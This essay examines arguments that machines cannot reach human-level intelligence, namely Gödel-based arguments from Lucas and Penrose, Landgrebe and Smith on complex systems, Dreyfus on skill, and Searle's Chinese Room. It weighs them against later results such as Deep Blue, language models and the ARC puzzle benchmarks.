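Lucas addressed this difficulty by supposing that somebody claims a certain machine is equivalent to Lucas's mind. If the claim is right and Lucas is consistent, the machine is consistent too, and he can conclude that its G is true. He thought people could reasonably assert their own consistency on informal grounds, though no formal system can prove its own.

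Putnam suggested to Lucas that people are inconsistent machines, since they do contradict themselves. In standard logic a contradiction is enough to prove any statement, so an inconsistent machine can prove its G. Lucas answered that people don't assert just anything, and that they treat contradictions as mistakes and correct them. He maintained that a machine that did the same would still be subject to Gödel's theorem.

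The logician Hartley Rogers proposed a machine that adopts unproved conjectures as axioms and drops any that lead to a contradiction. Lucas objected that the machine follows rules when it does this, so Gödel's method applies. He seems to have been wrong, because Gödel's theorem covers only collections of statements that a machine can list one by one without ever taking any back. The statements that Rogers's machine will accept for good need not form such a collection, since at any stage it may still have to drop one. Lucas also pointed out that the machine might adopt a false axiom that never led to a contradiction. That criticism is fair, but it shows only that the machine is fallible, as people are.

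### A machine that cannot identify its own program

Even if people are perfectly consistent, Lucas has to know that a particular machine is equivalent to his mind before he can conclude that the machine's Gödel sentence, G, is true. The philosopher Paul Benacerraf suggested in 1967 that a mind might be a machine without being able to find out which one.

Gödel had seen this possibility and drew a weaker conclusion than Lucas. Suppose some machine produces exactly the mathematical statements that humans could ever prove. If those statements are all true, the machine's G is also true, but no human could ever prove or refute it. So either the human mind surpasses every machine, or there are mathematical problems that people can never solve. Gödel called this conclusion a "mathematically established fact". He was convinced that the mind does surpass every machine, but he didn't think he had proved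 it.

Koellner examines the argument under assumptions that are very generous to Lucas. He considers an idealised mind that knows every truth of elementary logic, including ones with more symbols than the observable universe has particles. It also accepts everything that follows from what it knows, is never wrong, and knows what it knows. Under these assumptions Gödel's disjunction is provable. But William Reinhardt showed that they are also consistent with the mind being a machine, and Timothy Carlson showed that the mind could even know that it is a machine. It could not know which machine it is, just as you can know that some lottery ticket will win without knowing which one. Koellner hopes these results will put the early arguments to rest, and they do seem decisive unless someone adds a further assumption.

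Real people fall much further short of what Lucas describes than this idealised mind does. Reading aloud the 405 billion numbers in Llama-3.1-405B at one a second would take nearly 13,000 years, and the reader would still have to work out whether the program's mathematical claims were consistent.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel's Theorem* states that if Lucas is right, no machine could have the same cognitive abilities as humans. This is strictly correct, but the missing ability is tiny. Lucas thought engineers could build a machine to simulate any single piece of mind-like behaviour, and that machines might outdo people in nearly every respect. A typical person has never tried to establish the truth of a Gödel sentence, so a machine could reach human level without producing its own Gödel sentence.

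Lucas allowed that engineers might one day build something complicated enough to pass his test, but he would then call it a mind rather than a machine. His argument is therefore mainly about whether minds are machines, and it hardly limits what engineers can build.

### Penrose's two arguments

Penrose expects the difference between minds and computers to matter in practice. He revived the argument from Gödel in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and later stated its conclusion more carefully, as the claim that mathematicians do not use a "knowably sound algorithm", meaning one that can be known to give only true results. Koellner agrees that this conclusion follows, but mathematicians could still be using a sound algorithm without being able to know it is sound.

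In a reply to his critics, Penrose (1996) accepts that this is logically possible but finds it hard to believe. He argues that natural selection would have had to produce an algorithm that can handle very abstract modern mathematics, although such mathematics played no part in our ancestors' survival. He thinks evolution more likely favoured a general ability to understand, which he believes no computer can reproduce. But evolution could just as well have favoured a general ability to reason that a computer can reproduce, especially if that ability only had to be fairly reliable.

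Penrose doesn't think that mathematicians' mistakes defeat his argument. The computer scientist Drew McDermott had cited Alfred Kempe's flawed proof of the four-colour theorem, which mathematicians accepted for eleven years. Penrose answered that mathematicians can correct such errors, and that his argument concerns what they could see in principle. He asks how people could strive towards this ideal if they were mere computers. But a program can approach an ideal that no program can reach. For example, no program can tell, for every program, whether it will ever stop, but programmers can keep writing programs that get more cases right.

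He also argued that engineers who built an intelligent robot would know the process that produced it, even if the finished program was unimaginably complicated. He thought they could use that knowledge to work out the formal system that represents the robot's mathematical abilities, and Gödel's theorem would then apply. Today's developers know how they train a language model, but they can't tell from this whether the model's mathematical claims are consistent, and without knowing that, they can't conclude that its G is true.

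*Shadows of the Mind* (1994) contains a new argument, intended to work even if people don't know their own program. It runs roughly like this:

1. Suppose that a formal system F captures every method of mathematical proof that I could ever trust. In short, "I am F".
2. I trust these methods, so F proves only truths. The same must be true of F′, which is F with the added assumption "I am F".
3. By Gödel's theorem, the sentence G for F′ is true, but F′ cannot prove it.
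4. But I have just worked out that this sentence is true by assuming that I am F. F′ contains all my methods and that assumption, so it ought to be able to prove the sentence too.
5. This is a contradiction, so I am not F.

Chalmers (1995), in *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics*, attributed the contradiction to the assumption that we can know that we are sound. Another critic, Daryl McCullough, illustrated the problem with the sentence "This sentence is not an unassailable belief of Roger Penrose." If Penrose held it as an unassailable belief, it would be false. If he doesn't, it is true, and everyone else can see this but Penrose apparently can't. The puzzle doesn't depend on Penrose being a computer, so a similar contradiction in his argument may not show that he isn't one.

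Penrose called such sentences a travesty of his reasoning. He avoids the paradox by considering only simple mathematical claims, each stating that a particular computation never stops. He argues that a system that makes only such claims can trust itself without contradiction.

Logicians have since tried to make Penrose's argument precise. In *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, II*, Koellner (2018) argues that it needs a concept of truth that applies to statements about truth itself, where paradoxes such as "This sentence is false" arise. He built a formal system, DTK, that can handle such statements. In *Penrose's New Argument and Paradox*, Stern found that no consistent theory allows a straightforward version of the argument. He made Penrose's general strategy work in a different theory, but found the resulting argument implausible.

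*Analysis of Penrose's Second Argument Formalised in DTK System* defends two steps that Koellner had rejected, but still finds the argument partly inconclusive. The more recent *A Note on Gödel's First Disjunct Formalised in DTK System* (Corradini and Galvan, 2024) concludes that, under certain conditions, the mathematics people can know differs from what any formal system can prove. Specialists therefore still discuss the new argument, but its conclusion depends on conditions that a sceptic can reject.

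### Physics that no computer could simulate

If mathematical understanding isn't computable and the brain is a physical object, the brain must use a physical process that no computer can simulate. Ordinary randomness wouldn't be enough, because engineers can connect a computer to a random source. Penrose therefore thinks physics needs a new law.

Penrose looks for a non-computable process in a gap in quantum theory. The theory describes a particle as being in a combination of several states, but a measurement always finds it in just one, and physicists disagree about how this happens. Penrose thinks that the way gravity bends space and time makes these combinations unstable, so that each eventually collapses into one state. He and Stuart Hameroff propose that this happens in microtubules, tiny protein tubes inside cells, and that the collapse can alter the strength of many synapses at once.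 Penrose suggests that the result of each collapse is neither random nor computable.

Penrose admits that nobody has found this new theory, and calls his reasons for expecting it to be non-computable "far from conclusive". Other physicists had already published a very similar account of how nature selects a state, in which the choice is purely random. It is also unclear how a delicate quantum state could survive inside microtubules and spread from one neuron to the next, which Penrose calls a fundamental problem. He has independent reasons for wanting to change quantum theory, but much of the case for a non-computable change comes from his argument from Gödel's theorem. If that argument fails, there is little reason to look for such physics in the brain.

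Unlike Lucas, Penrose denies that computers could match human performance in general. He doesn't believe a computer-controlled robot could keep up an easy, intelligent conversation, and he expects sensitive enough questioning would usually expose a computer eventually. His denial applies only to computers, not to Chalmers's artificial device that uses the same physics as the brain.

Penrose's practical predictions have held up poorly. In five-minute conversations, GPT-4.5 convinced most interrogators that it was human, though Penrose set no time limit on the questioning, so short tests can't refute him. AlphaProof and a companion geometry program, AlphaGeometry 2, together reached silver-medal standard at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. They ran on ordinary chips and did far better than a typical person could. If understanding is as important to mathematics as Penrose thinks,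 it is surprising that computers can get so far without it.

### Landgrebe and Smith on complex systems

*Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, by the AI entrepreneur Jobst Landgrebe and the philosopher Barry Smith, came out in 2022, with a second edition in 2025. Smith's colleague at the University at Buffalo, Rapaport (2023), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, sets out its argument in eight steps. The main ones are:

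1. The only way to engineer human-level intelligence is to emulate the human neurocognitive system in software.
2. Emulating it requires a mathematical model that predicts its behaviour.
3. The human brain is a complex system, and it is mathematically impossible to build such a model of a complex system.
4. So human-level machine intelligence is impossible.

The usual statistical methods fail for complex systems in this sense because averages lose essential information about them and their behaviour depends on more than the last step or two of their history. In a conversation, for example, knowing what most people say after "How are you?" doesn't tell you what your sister will say, and her answer may depend on a quarrel you had last year. Landgrebe and Smith add that any approximate model of a complex system will diverge exponentially from reality.

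Rapaport's first objection is that Landgrebe and Smith claim more than they show. They say that human-level machine intelligence is mathematically impossible, like a program that can tell whether any program will stop. Turing proved that such a program would lead to a contradiction, but Landgrebe and Smith give no comparable proof. They show at most that no *known* mathematics is adequate, and they cite physicists such as Richard Feynman who ruled out the necessary revolution in mathematics. But they also expect mathematicians to discover new types of models. Even the textbook they cite on complex systems describes such systems as algorithmic and rejects the idea that nobody will ever understand them.

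His more important objection is to the first step. He distinguishes *simulating* an ability (producing the same results by any method) from *emulating* it (following the same procedure in detail). A pocket calculator simulates a clerk's addition without emulating the clerk. Human-level machine intelligence requires only simulation, and since people vary widely in ability, a machine only has to fall somewhere within the human range.

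That also answers the point about exponential drift. A weather model can't predict whether it will rain in a given town on a given day next year, but it can produce realistic weather. If somebody could make an exact copy of a person, the copy's life would soon diverge from the original's because the two would have different experiences, but nobody would conclude that the copy had stopped being intelligent.

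Rapaport makes a similar point about the outside world, which is also too complex for anyone to model fully. People manage with partial and often mistaken models, and would be overwhelmed if they tried to take everything into account. A machine could presumably manage with such models too. Landgrebe and Smith reply, in effect, that inexact predictions aren't good enough for complex tasks in natural environments, but they don't explain why this stops machines and not people.

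Rapaport doesn't show that anyone will succeed. He agrees with Landgrebe and Smith that statistical learning alone is probably not enough, and thinks researchers will have to combine it with other methods, such as explicit rules for common sense. He compares their argument to saying that nobody can reach the moon because no ladder is long enough. The comparison is fair, but it supports optimism only if there is another method that works.

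### What machines were supposed to be unable to do

Landgrebe and Smith clearly deny that machines can match human performance, so their claims are easier to test than Lucas's. They hold that mastery of language is necessary and sufficient for general intelligence, and that machines can't master language. They think no one could even begin to collect the data needed to train a neural network to respond appropriately throughout any conversation.

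By 2022, developers were training models on more than a trillion tokens of text, and language models now hold long conversations on almost any subject. In 2023, Rapaport thought that ChatGPT's responses arguably suited a conversation as a whole, though he denied that it understood them. Conversing well doesn't require exact prediction, since these models do it even though their predictions of each next token are quite uncertain. A transformer can also use more than the last step or two of a conversation, though it has no access to a quarrel from last year unless somebody supplies a record of it.

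A defender could say that this falls short of mastery, since nearly everyone who had unlimited time could tell GPT-4 from a person. Landgrebe and Smith also gave more specific examples of how machines would fail, such as missing a pun or answering an urgent cry for help with a routine question. Current chatbots can explain most familiar puns, and they usually tell someone who describes a heart attack to call an ambulance, but they have badly mishandled some users in a suicidal crisis. People also miss puns and panic in emergencies, so occasional failures don't show that a machine is below human level.

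Landgrebe and Smith say that self-driving cars need the kind of reliability that mathematical proof provides, and that nobody can attain it with complex systems. Waymo has run driverless taxis for the public since 2020, and its own researchers report that the taxis have fewer serious crashes per mile than human drivers in the same areas. The cars keep to areas that the company has mapped, and staff can give remote guidance when a car gets stuck. Nobody has proved that either the cars or human drivers are safe. As Rapaport says, what matters is whether the total number of serious accidents falls.

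## Dreyfus and Searle on skill and understanding

Like Landgrebe and Smith after him, the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus expected machines to fail at everyday conversation. From the mid-1960s he argued that digital computers could not cope with ordinary situations, because people handle them by skill and a sense of what matters rather than by applying rules to facts. John Searle, later his colleague at Berkeley, was willing to grant machines any level of performance. He imagined a program that answers questions in Chinese as well as a native speaker, and argued that it would still understand nothing. Engineers could refute Dreyfus by building a machine that copes with ordinary situations, but such a machine would not refute Searle, whose argument already allows for it.

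### Four assumptions behind the optimism

In 1957 Herbert Simon predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and prove an important new theorem. The RAND Corporation, a research institute in California, recruited Dreyfus to evaluate the AI programme that Simon and Allen Newell ran there. According to Brey (2001), the contact came through Dreyfus's brother Stuart, a computer specialist at RAND. *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (Dreyfus, 1965) compared the researchers with alchemists, who had distilled quicksilver from what looked like dirt and then spent centuries failing to turn lead into gold. Dreyfus found much the same history of quick success on easy cases followed by stagnation in game playing, problem solving, translation and pattern recognition.

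Dreyfus (1972), in *What Computers Can't Do*, asked why the researchers stayed so confident, and traced their confidence to four assumptions.

| Assumption | What it claims | Dreyfus's objection |
|---|---|---|
| Biological | The brain works in discrete steps, with some equivalent of on/off switches | Neurons fire all-or-nothing pulses, but the rate of firing may carry the message, and a rate varies continuously |
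| Psychological | The mind applies formal rules to bits of information | People often see what matters without any sign of a rule-governed search |
| Epistemological | Logical formulas can express everything people understand | A formula can describe behaviour that nobody produces by using the formula |
| Ontological | The world consists of facts that are independent of one another | People meet things as parts of a situation that already has meaning for them |

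The objection to the epistemological assumption is that behavior can fit a rule without being produced by applying it. A planet's orbit fits a differential equation, but the planet doesn't solve one. Similarly, a scientist might find equations that fit a cyclist's movements, but this would not show that the cyclist applies them.

Dreyfus conceded that a computer could in principle calculate the physical and chemical processes in a brain step by step, but he thought psychologists would learn nothing from this about how the mind works. He also thought the calculation might be hopelessly slow, since a chemical solution can settle in moments into a state that a machine would need centuries to calculate. His objection to brain emulation was therefore partly about computing power.

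Even if all four objections are sound, they only remove reasons for confidence, because AI researchers could be wrong about the brain and still build a machine that works. Seymour Papert, a mathematician at MIT, similarly accused Dreyfus of treating his own inability to imagine how an algorithm would work as a reason to believe that none could, in a long and angry reply titled *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* (The Daily Papert). Papert is right about the logic, so Dreyfus's case for failure depends on his account of what people do instead of following rules.

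### Skill

Dreyfus took his best example from Simon's own evidence. Newell and Simon had asked a chess player to think aloud. The player began, "Again I notice that one of his pieces is not defended, the Rook", and only then started working through moves and replies. Dreyfus called the noticing "zeroing in" and the working through of moves "counting out".

Simon believed that the player had found the rook by an unconscious search that followed rules of thumb. Dreyfus replied that if the unconscious search is fast and accurate, the player should let it run until it finds the best move, and if it is poor, he gains nothing by starting with it. Dreyfus thought it more likely that the player was dimly aware of the whole board, and that this awareness made one part of it look promising. His objection to Simon isn't decisive, because a fast, rough search could be a useful first step before a slow,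 exact one. But noticing a promising part of the board does seem to be a different activity from searching through moves.

In *Mind over Machine* (1986), the Dreyfus brothers described how people acquire such skill. A learner driver follows rules, such as changing gear at a certain speed. After experiencing thousands of situations and seeing what worked in each, the driver just changes gear when it feels right. On this account beginners start with rules, so a programmer who asks experts for their rules gets the ones they used as beginners. The brothers also had Julio Kaplan, an international chess master, play at five seconds a move while adding up numbers read out to him about once a second. He more than held his own against a slightly weaker master. That suggests good chess needs little conscious calculation, though one player's games are weak evidence and don't show what his brain was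 doing unconsciously.

Programs have since reproduced both activities. AlphaZero's network picks out promising moves, and its search then counts out the replies. In 2024 researchers at Google DeepMind trained a network that reached grandmaster strength in fast online games against people without exploring any replies. It had learned from millions of positions that a conventional program had scored by searching. This supports Dreyfus's view that skill is built by practice and needs no explicit rules of play, and it also shows that a digital computer can have such skill.

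### The body

Dreyfus thought that people's sense of what matters comes from having bodies and needs. Anthony Oettinger, a computer scientist who wrote the preface to the 1972 book, said Dreyfus saw computers as limited "not so much by being mindless, as by having no body". Dreyfus later argued that recognising chairs as people do requires knowing what sitting is for. That knowledge involves knees that bend, getting tired, and tables of a certain height, and nobody learns it as a list of facts.

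His claim was about digital computers, not artificial machines in general. He saw no reason why engineers couldn't build an intelligent body out of components sufficiently like human ones.

The sociologist Harry Collins questioned the body's role in understanding by citing a case that the neurologist Oliver Sacks had described. Madeleine had been blind from birth and had never really used her hands because of cerebral palsy, but she was highly knowledgeable, mostly from books others had read to her. Collins concluded that someone can acquire a great deal of human understanding through language, with very little bodily experience of what it describes. Dreyfus answered that Madeleine still had a body, with a front and a back, and feelings and needs like other people's. Her case shows that a person can manage with much less bodily skill than most people have, but it can't show that a machine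 could manage without any.

### The frame problem

A program that acts on the world must keep track of what its actions change and what they leave unchanged. In 1969 John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes pointed out that this is awkward to express in logic, a difficulty known as the frame problem. Suppose a program records 1,000 facts about a room and can perform 100 actions. A rule for the effects of moving a cup doesn't specify whether the door is still shut. To cover every case, the programmer needs up to 100,000 statements, nearly all of them stating that a particular action leaves a particular fact unchanged.

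The obvious remedy is a general rule that everything stays the same unless another rule specifies a change. After about twenty years, logicians had largely managed to state such a rule without absurd results. Philosophers use the same name for the broader problem of how a system can tell what is relevant without examining everything, which such a rule doesn't address.

Daniel Dennett illustrated the broader problem with a story about robots that have to fetch a spare battery from a room containing a time bomb. The battery and the bomb are on the same wagon. The first robot pulls out the wagon and blows up because it never considered that the bomb would come too. Its designers build another that works out all the consequences of its actions. The bomb goes off just after this robot has proved that moving the wagon won't change the colour of the walls. A third robot has instructions to ignore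 irrelevant consequences, and it sits outside the room identifying thousands of them to ignore.

In 1965 Dreyfus had used a similar example about betting on horses. A gambler usually considers a horse's age, jockey and past performance. Occasionally something else decides the race, such as an allergy to goldenrod or a quarrel between the jockey and the owner. A machine that checks every such possibility will never finish, and one that leaves some out will sometimes do worse than an intelligent person.

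More computing power helps less than one might expect with working out which facts are relevant. Marvin Minsky of MIT estimated that great intelligence would take about a million facts. A machine performing 4 × 10^15 operations a second, the rated speed of an H100, could check every combination of three facts in about 40 seconds if each combination took one operation. Checking every combination of four would take about four months. Relevance is therefore another source of the combinatorial explosion that Lighthill blamed for AI's failures.

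But people don't check those combinations either, and they often miss what matters. Few gamblers, for example, know about the goldenrod. Dreyfus admitted that a machine restricted to the usual facts might beat the average gambler, and from the 1980s Bill Benter made a fortune on Hong Kong races with a statistical model. The model did better when he combined its estimates with the public betting odds, which presumably reflected things that other gamblers had noticed and his data had left out. Human-level performance requires a sense of relevance only about as good as a person's, and a machine can get some of that by using people's judgments.

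Attempts to supply common sense fact by fact went roughly as Dreyfus expected. Minsky admitted that the programs of the 1960s would "bog down inexorably as the information files grow". In 1984 Douglas Lenat began the Cyc project, whose staff spent decades writing down everyday knowledge in logical form. They recorded many times Minsky's figure of a million facts. The system had some commercial uses but never came close to general intelligence.

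### His forecasts, and the chess game

In 1965 Dreyfus sorted intelligent activities into four areas and said how far digital computers would get in each.

| Area | Examples he gave | His forecast | What digital computers have done |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rote association | Memory games, word-by-word dictionaries | Success | Succeeded |
| Simple formal problems | Nim, checkers, reading a typed page | Success | Succeeded |
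| Complex formal problems | Chess, Go, difficult proofs | Only limited success | Beat the best players at chess in 1997 and at Go by 2017 |
| Everyday, informal activity | Riddles, translation in context, distorted patterns | No success | Translate well, recognise most objects and answer many riddles |

Dreyfus's forecasts for the two harder areas looked very good for a long time. A committee of the National Academy of Sciences reported in 1966 that there was no immediate prospect of useful machine translation, and good general translation took about another fifty years. Dreyfus was too pessimistic about reading machines. He suggested that machines able to read ordinary books and journals were receding over the horizon, but in 1976 Ray Kurzweil introduced one that read them aloud to blind people. Dreyfus's claim that "the boundary is near", meaning the limit on what AI could do, also turned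 out to be badly wrong.

Dreyfus wrote in 1965 that no program could *yet* play even amateur chess, which was about right. One had recently lost to a ten-year-old novice. He did not say, as people often claim, that no computer would ever play good chess, and he accepted that a machine could in principle calculate every possible game. But he also wrote that because a practical program has to discard most lines of play, "there will always be games that people can win and machines cannot", which is a stronger claim than his defenders sometimes admit he made.

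In 1967 Dreyfus played MacHack, a chess program by Richard Greenblatt of MIT, and lost. The defeat was embarrassing but refuted little, since he was by his own account a rank amateur. He made a riskier claim in 1972, when he wrote that MacHack seemed to have stopped improving and that this was just what one would expect given the limitations of digital computers.

Deep Blue beat Kasparov in 1997, thirty years later than Simon had predicted, but its victory also counted against Dreyfus. Dreyfus had cited an estimate that a human player considers fewer than 100 positions before a move. Deep Blue could examine 3.6 × 10^10 in three minutes, at least 360 million times as many. People don't play chess that way, as Dreyfus argued, but he wrongly concluded that a machine would have to play as they do to beat them. He had also suggested that a player with a machine to count out moves would be a formidable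 opponent. For some years after 1997, teams of people and computers did play better than either alone, but today's programs gain little from human help.

### Neural networks and language models

Whether neural networks refute Dreyfus depends on whether one considers his narrow claim, that programs made of explicit rules and facts will never match everyday human intelligence, or his broad claim, that no digital computer ever will.

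In 1965 Dreyfus wrote that progress on everyday activities would have to wait for computers of an entirely different sort, of which the brain was the only existing prototype. By 1972 he had narrowed this claim. He noted that a digital computer could simulate a network of randomly connected neurons, and that such a network might not follow any rules a psychologist could write down. He explained that his target was the kind of program Simon and Minsky were writing.

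Dreyfus and Dreyfus welcomed the revival of neural networks in the 1980s. They describe two schools of AI, one that modeled intelligence as problem solving and used logic, and another that modeled it as learning and used statistics. A network can learn from examples without anyone first working out a theory of the subject, which removes much of the old objection.

In the 1992 edition of his book, Dreyfus shifted his objection to how neural networks generalise. Any set of examples fits many patterns, and a network may learn one that no person would. He told a story about an army network that seemed to have learned to spot tanks in photographs but had instead learned to tell sunny days from cloudy ones. Nobody has traced the story to an experiment. He argued that to generalise as people do, a network would have to share their sense of which similarities matter, which would probably require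 a body and needs like theirs.

Language models are a hard test of that argument. They have no bodies or needs and run on digital computers, yet they usually interpret ambiguous sentences as people would. When asked what happens to a spoon if somebody carries away the cup it is in, a model will answer that the spoon goes too, although nobody gave it a list of the facts that stay the same. During training, the network learned how much weight to give the other words when processing each word, so it never has to examine and reject every irrelevant fact. Irrelevant details in a question can still mislead these models, as they can mislead people.

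A follower of Dreyfus can answer that the models get their sense of relevance from billions of sentences written by people with bodies. This explanation of the ability's origin is reasonable, and it fits the fact that models need far more text than any child hears. But it doesn't save the forecast, because a machine that can acquire the ability second-hand doesn't need a body to have it. Dreyfus's argument is still plausible for abilities that people rarely put into words, such as tying a shoelace or calming a frightened animal. Most of those abilities fall outside the intellectual tasks that define human-level machine intelligence.

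Papert was right that somebody would find the algorithms. Many of them were neural networks, though, and in 1969 he and Minsky had published the best-known critique of the networks of the time.

### The Chinese Room

Searle (1980) wrote *Minds, Brains, and Programs* in response to programs by Roger Schank and colleagues at Yale that answered questions about short stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, it arrives burned, and he storms out without paying. A person asked whether he ate it would say no, although this isn't stated in the story. Schank's programs could also answer no, because they contained a "script" of what normally happens in restaurants.

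Searle had no quarrel with using such programs to study the mind, a position he called weak AI. His target was what he called strong AI. Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument* quotes his definition, on which a computer with the right program literally understands and has other mental states. (Some forecasters have since used "strong AI" to mean human-level ability, which is a different thing.) He argued against it with a thought experiment:

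1. Searle, who knows no Chinese, sits locked in a room with several batches of Chinese writing and a rulebook in English.
2. The rulebook tells him which Chinese symbols to hand out in response to the ones he receives. It identifies them only by their shapes.
3. The people outside call the batches a script, a story and some questions. They call the rulebook a program, and what he hands out answers. He knows none of this.
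4. With practice, his answers become as good as a native speaker's.
5. He has done everything that a computer running the program would do, and he still doesn't understand a word of Chinese.
6. So running a program is not enough for understanding.

Dreyfus doubted that anyone could write the rulebook. Searle assumes that the programmers could have any rulebook they like, so his argument applies whether people wrote the rules or a network learned them. For a modern language model, the rulebook would contain billions of numbers and instructions for multiplying them.

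The *systems reply* is that Searle is only one part of the room, and that the whole system, including the rulebook and his scratch paper, understands Chinese, just as a brain can understand it although no single neuron does. Searle answers that he could memorise the rulebook, do all the calculations in his head and work outdoors. Then the whole system would be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese. Some defenders say he would then contain two subsystems, one that understands English and one that understands Chinese. Searle replies that the English one knows that "hamburgers" refers to hamburgers, while the other knows only that "squiggle squiggle" is followed by "squoggle squoggle".

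Searle argues that if he doesn't understand Chinese, a system inside him can't either, because it is just a part of him. But parts often have properties that the whole lacks. A man's brain can weigh three pounds, for example, although the man weighs much more. Searle needs a specific reason why a part can't understand something that the whole doesn't, but he mostly relies on how absurd the alternative seems.

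The scale of the task should also make readers distrust their intuitions. Llama-3.1-405B needs about 8 × 10^11 operations for each token (a word or piece of a word), so a man doing one operation a second would take about 26,000 years to produce one token. Nobody has experience of such a system. Searle could fairly reply that slowness is irrelevant, since a person who thought a million times more slowly would presumably still understand. This is also why added computing power can't answer him. It lets a machine run the same program faster or run a longer one, but he claims that no program is enough for understanding.

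The *robot reply* is to put the computer in a robot with a camera and limbs, so that its symbols have some connection with real hamburgers. Searle responds by imagining himself inside the robot in place of the computer. Some of the Chinese symbols he receives now come from the camera, and some of those he hands out move the legs, but he doesn't know that, and his work hasn't changed. He also points out that anyone who makes this reply gives up the claim that thinking is only a matter of manipulating symbols. Dreyfus would have expected a body to make a great difference to what the machine could do, but Searle denies that it would affect whether the machine understands.

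In the *brain-simulator reply*, the program copies the firing of every neuron in a Chinese speaker's brain. Searle imagines a man who opens and closes valves in a huge network of water pipes, with one connection for each synapse. After the man operates the right valves in sequence, the Chinese answer comes out at the far end. Searle thinks it is obvious that neither the man nor the pipes understand Chinese. If Searle is right, a perfect emulation of the kind Chalmers discussed would have no understanding either, whether it needed 10^15 or 10^21 FLOP/s.

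### What the brain has that a program lacks

Searle thinks that understanding depends on the brain's "causal powers", meaning its ability to produce mental states through its chemistry and physics. He compares this to how plants make sugar by photosynthesis. Nobody expects a computer simulation of photosynthesis to produce sugar, and he sees no better reason to expect a simulation of understanding to understand. He agrees that a machine can think, because he regards the brain as a machine. He also allows that Martians might think with brains made of different stuff, and that engineers might build a device with the necessary powers.

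Searle doesn't say which processes have these powers or how anyone could recognise them. His comparison with sugar also assumes what he needs to show, because some simulations do reproduce what they simulate. A simulated calculator really does add, and a proof found by a simulated mathematician is still valid. Functionalists think understanding is like addition, while Searle thinks it is like sugar, and the Chinese room thought experiment doesn't settle which view is right.

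Searle's most important concession for forecasting is that a machine could match people's abilities in some area and still have no *intentionality*, the philosophers' word for the way a belief or a wish is about something. His example is a desk adding machine, which calculates without understanding what its numbers mean. He also says that if a robot behaved like a person over a wide enough range, we would find it irresistible to suppose that it had a mind, as long as we didn't know it was running a program.

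Nothing in Searle's paper therefore rules out human-level machine intelligence, defined as an ability to do intellectual tasks. A machine could do an accountant's job, pass Turing's test and prove new theorems while understanding nothing in his sense. People who cite the Chinese Room as a reason to expect machines to fail also assume that performing that well requires understanding. This may be true of people, but Searle assumes it is false of the man in the room.

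### What evidence can settle

Engineers have tested Dreyfus's forecasts by trying to build the machines. His narrow claim about rules and facts has held up well, despite decades of work by people who wanted to refute it. His broad claim about digital computers has failed for chess, Go, translation and most pattern recognition. Whether intelligence requires a body is still partly open, because language models learn from text written by people who have bodies. A system that learned without any human text or examples would be a better test, but nobody has built one that acquired anything like human common sense.

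Some of Searle's claims are empirical too. He admits he hasn't proved that people understand stories without running something like Schank's program. He says only that nobody has given a reason to believe they run one. Psychologists and neuroscientists could in principle find out whether people do. Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, extract further predictions from the intuitions behind the Chinese room, but acknowledge that an argument's author may not accept the predictions others extract from it.

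No test of behaviour can settle Searle's central claim, that no program is enough for understanding. Suppose surgeons replaced a Chinese speaker's neurons one at a time with chips that run a program and send exactly the same signals. She would go on speaking Chinese and, if asked, would still say that she understood it. If Searle is right, she would have stopped understanding at some stage, but no one could find out when by questioning her.

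## Claims that today's systems lack an essential part of intelligence

Searle's argument applies to every possible program, but François Chollet, Yann LeCun and Gary Marcus make narrower claims. They accept that machines could match people, but each thinks that the method behind current systems leaves out something essential. Engineers can test these claims by looking for the missing part in current systems or by adding it. Such a claim implies that human-level machine intelligence is a long way off only if the missing part will take a long time to find, though people often draw that conclusion from the claim alone.

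### Intelligence as efficient learning

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), Chollet, then an engineer at Google, argued that AI researchers were measuring the wrong thing. Developers can give a program almost any level of skill at one task if they build in enough knowledge or let it practise for long enough. He therefore defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. Without its weights, his formula for a system that reaches a given level of skill is

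intelligence = average of [generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience)],

where the average covers a range of tasks. *Priors* are what the system already knows about a task when it starts. *Experience* is the useful information it receives while learning. *Generalisation difficulty* is how far the solution goes beyond what the learner has already met. Chollet measured all of them relative to the length of the shortest program that solves the task.

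Suppose two programs reach the same skill at a task with a difficulty of 0.6. One has priors of 0.1 and needs experience of 0.2, so it scores 0.6 / (0.1 + 0.2) = 2. The other has priors of 0.5 and needs experience of 0.7, so it scores 0.6 / (0.5 + 0.7) = 0.5. By this definition, the first is four times as intelligent as the second, even though both perform the task equally well.

Nobody can calculate the formula for a real system, because no general method finds the shortest program for a task, so researchers need a substitute test. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about Chollet's proposal, also questions the definition itself. It accepts that learning efficiently is a sign of intelligence but doubts that this is all people ordinarily mean by the word. An elderly judge, for example, may be slow to learn a new card game and still be very intelligent. Human-level machine intelligence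 also depends on what a machine can do, not how efficiently it learns, so a machine that needed ten thousand years of practice to do what people do would still qualify.

### The ARC puzzles

Chollet's stand-in was a set of puzzles, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now known as ARC-AGI-1. The solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids and has to work out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. Every puzzle has a different rule, but the rules use only basic ideas such as objects, counting and symmetry. The puzzles are meant to keep solvers' priors similar and their experience small, so that differences in score reflect differences in efficiency.

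In *ARC-AGI-2*, Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2025) describe a puzzle from a harder second set. The grid contains a rectangular frame with holes and some coloured shapes. The solver has to crop the grid to the frame, resize each shape, and place it in the hole with the same outline. Each step is simple, but the solver has to notice from a few examples that all of them apply. People took 2.7 minutes on average to complete a puzzle from this set.

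The third set, ARC-AGI-3, consists of small video games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells and chooses one action at a time, without being told the controls, the rules or how to win. The score for each level is the square of the ratio of the number of actions a fairly good human player needed to the number the machine used. A machine that takes 100 actions where the person took ten scores 1% for that level, however long it thinks between actions.

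| Test | Date | System | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 2020 | Contest winner, using brute-force search | 20% |
| ARC-AGI-1 | 2024 | GPT-4o | 5% |
| ARC-AGI-1 | December 2024 | Preview of o3 | 75.7%, or 87.5% with 172 times the computation |
| ARC-AGI-2 | May 2025 | o3 | 3.0% |
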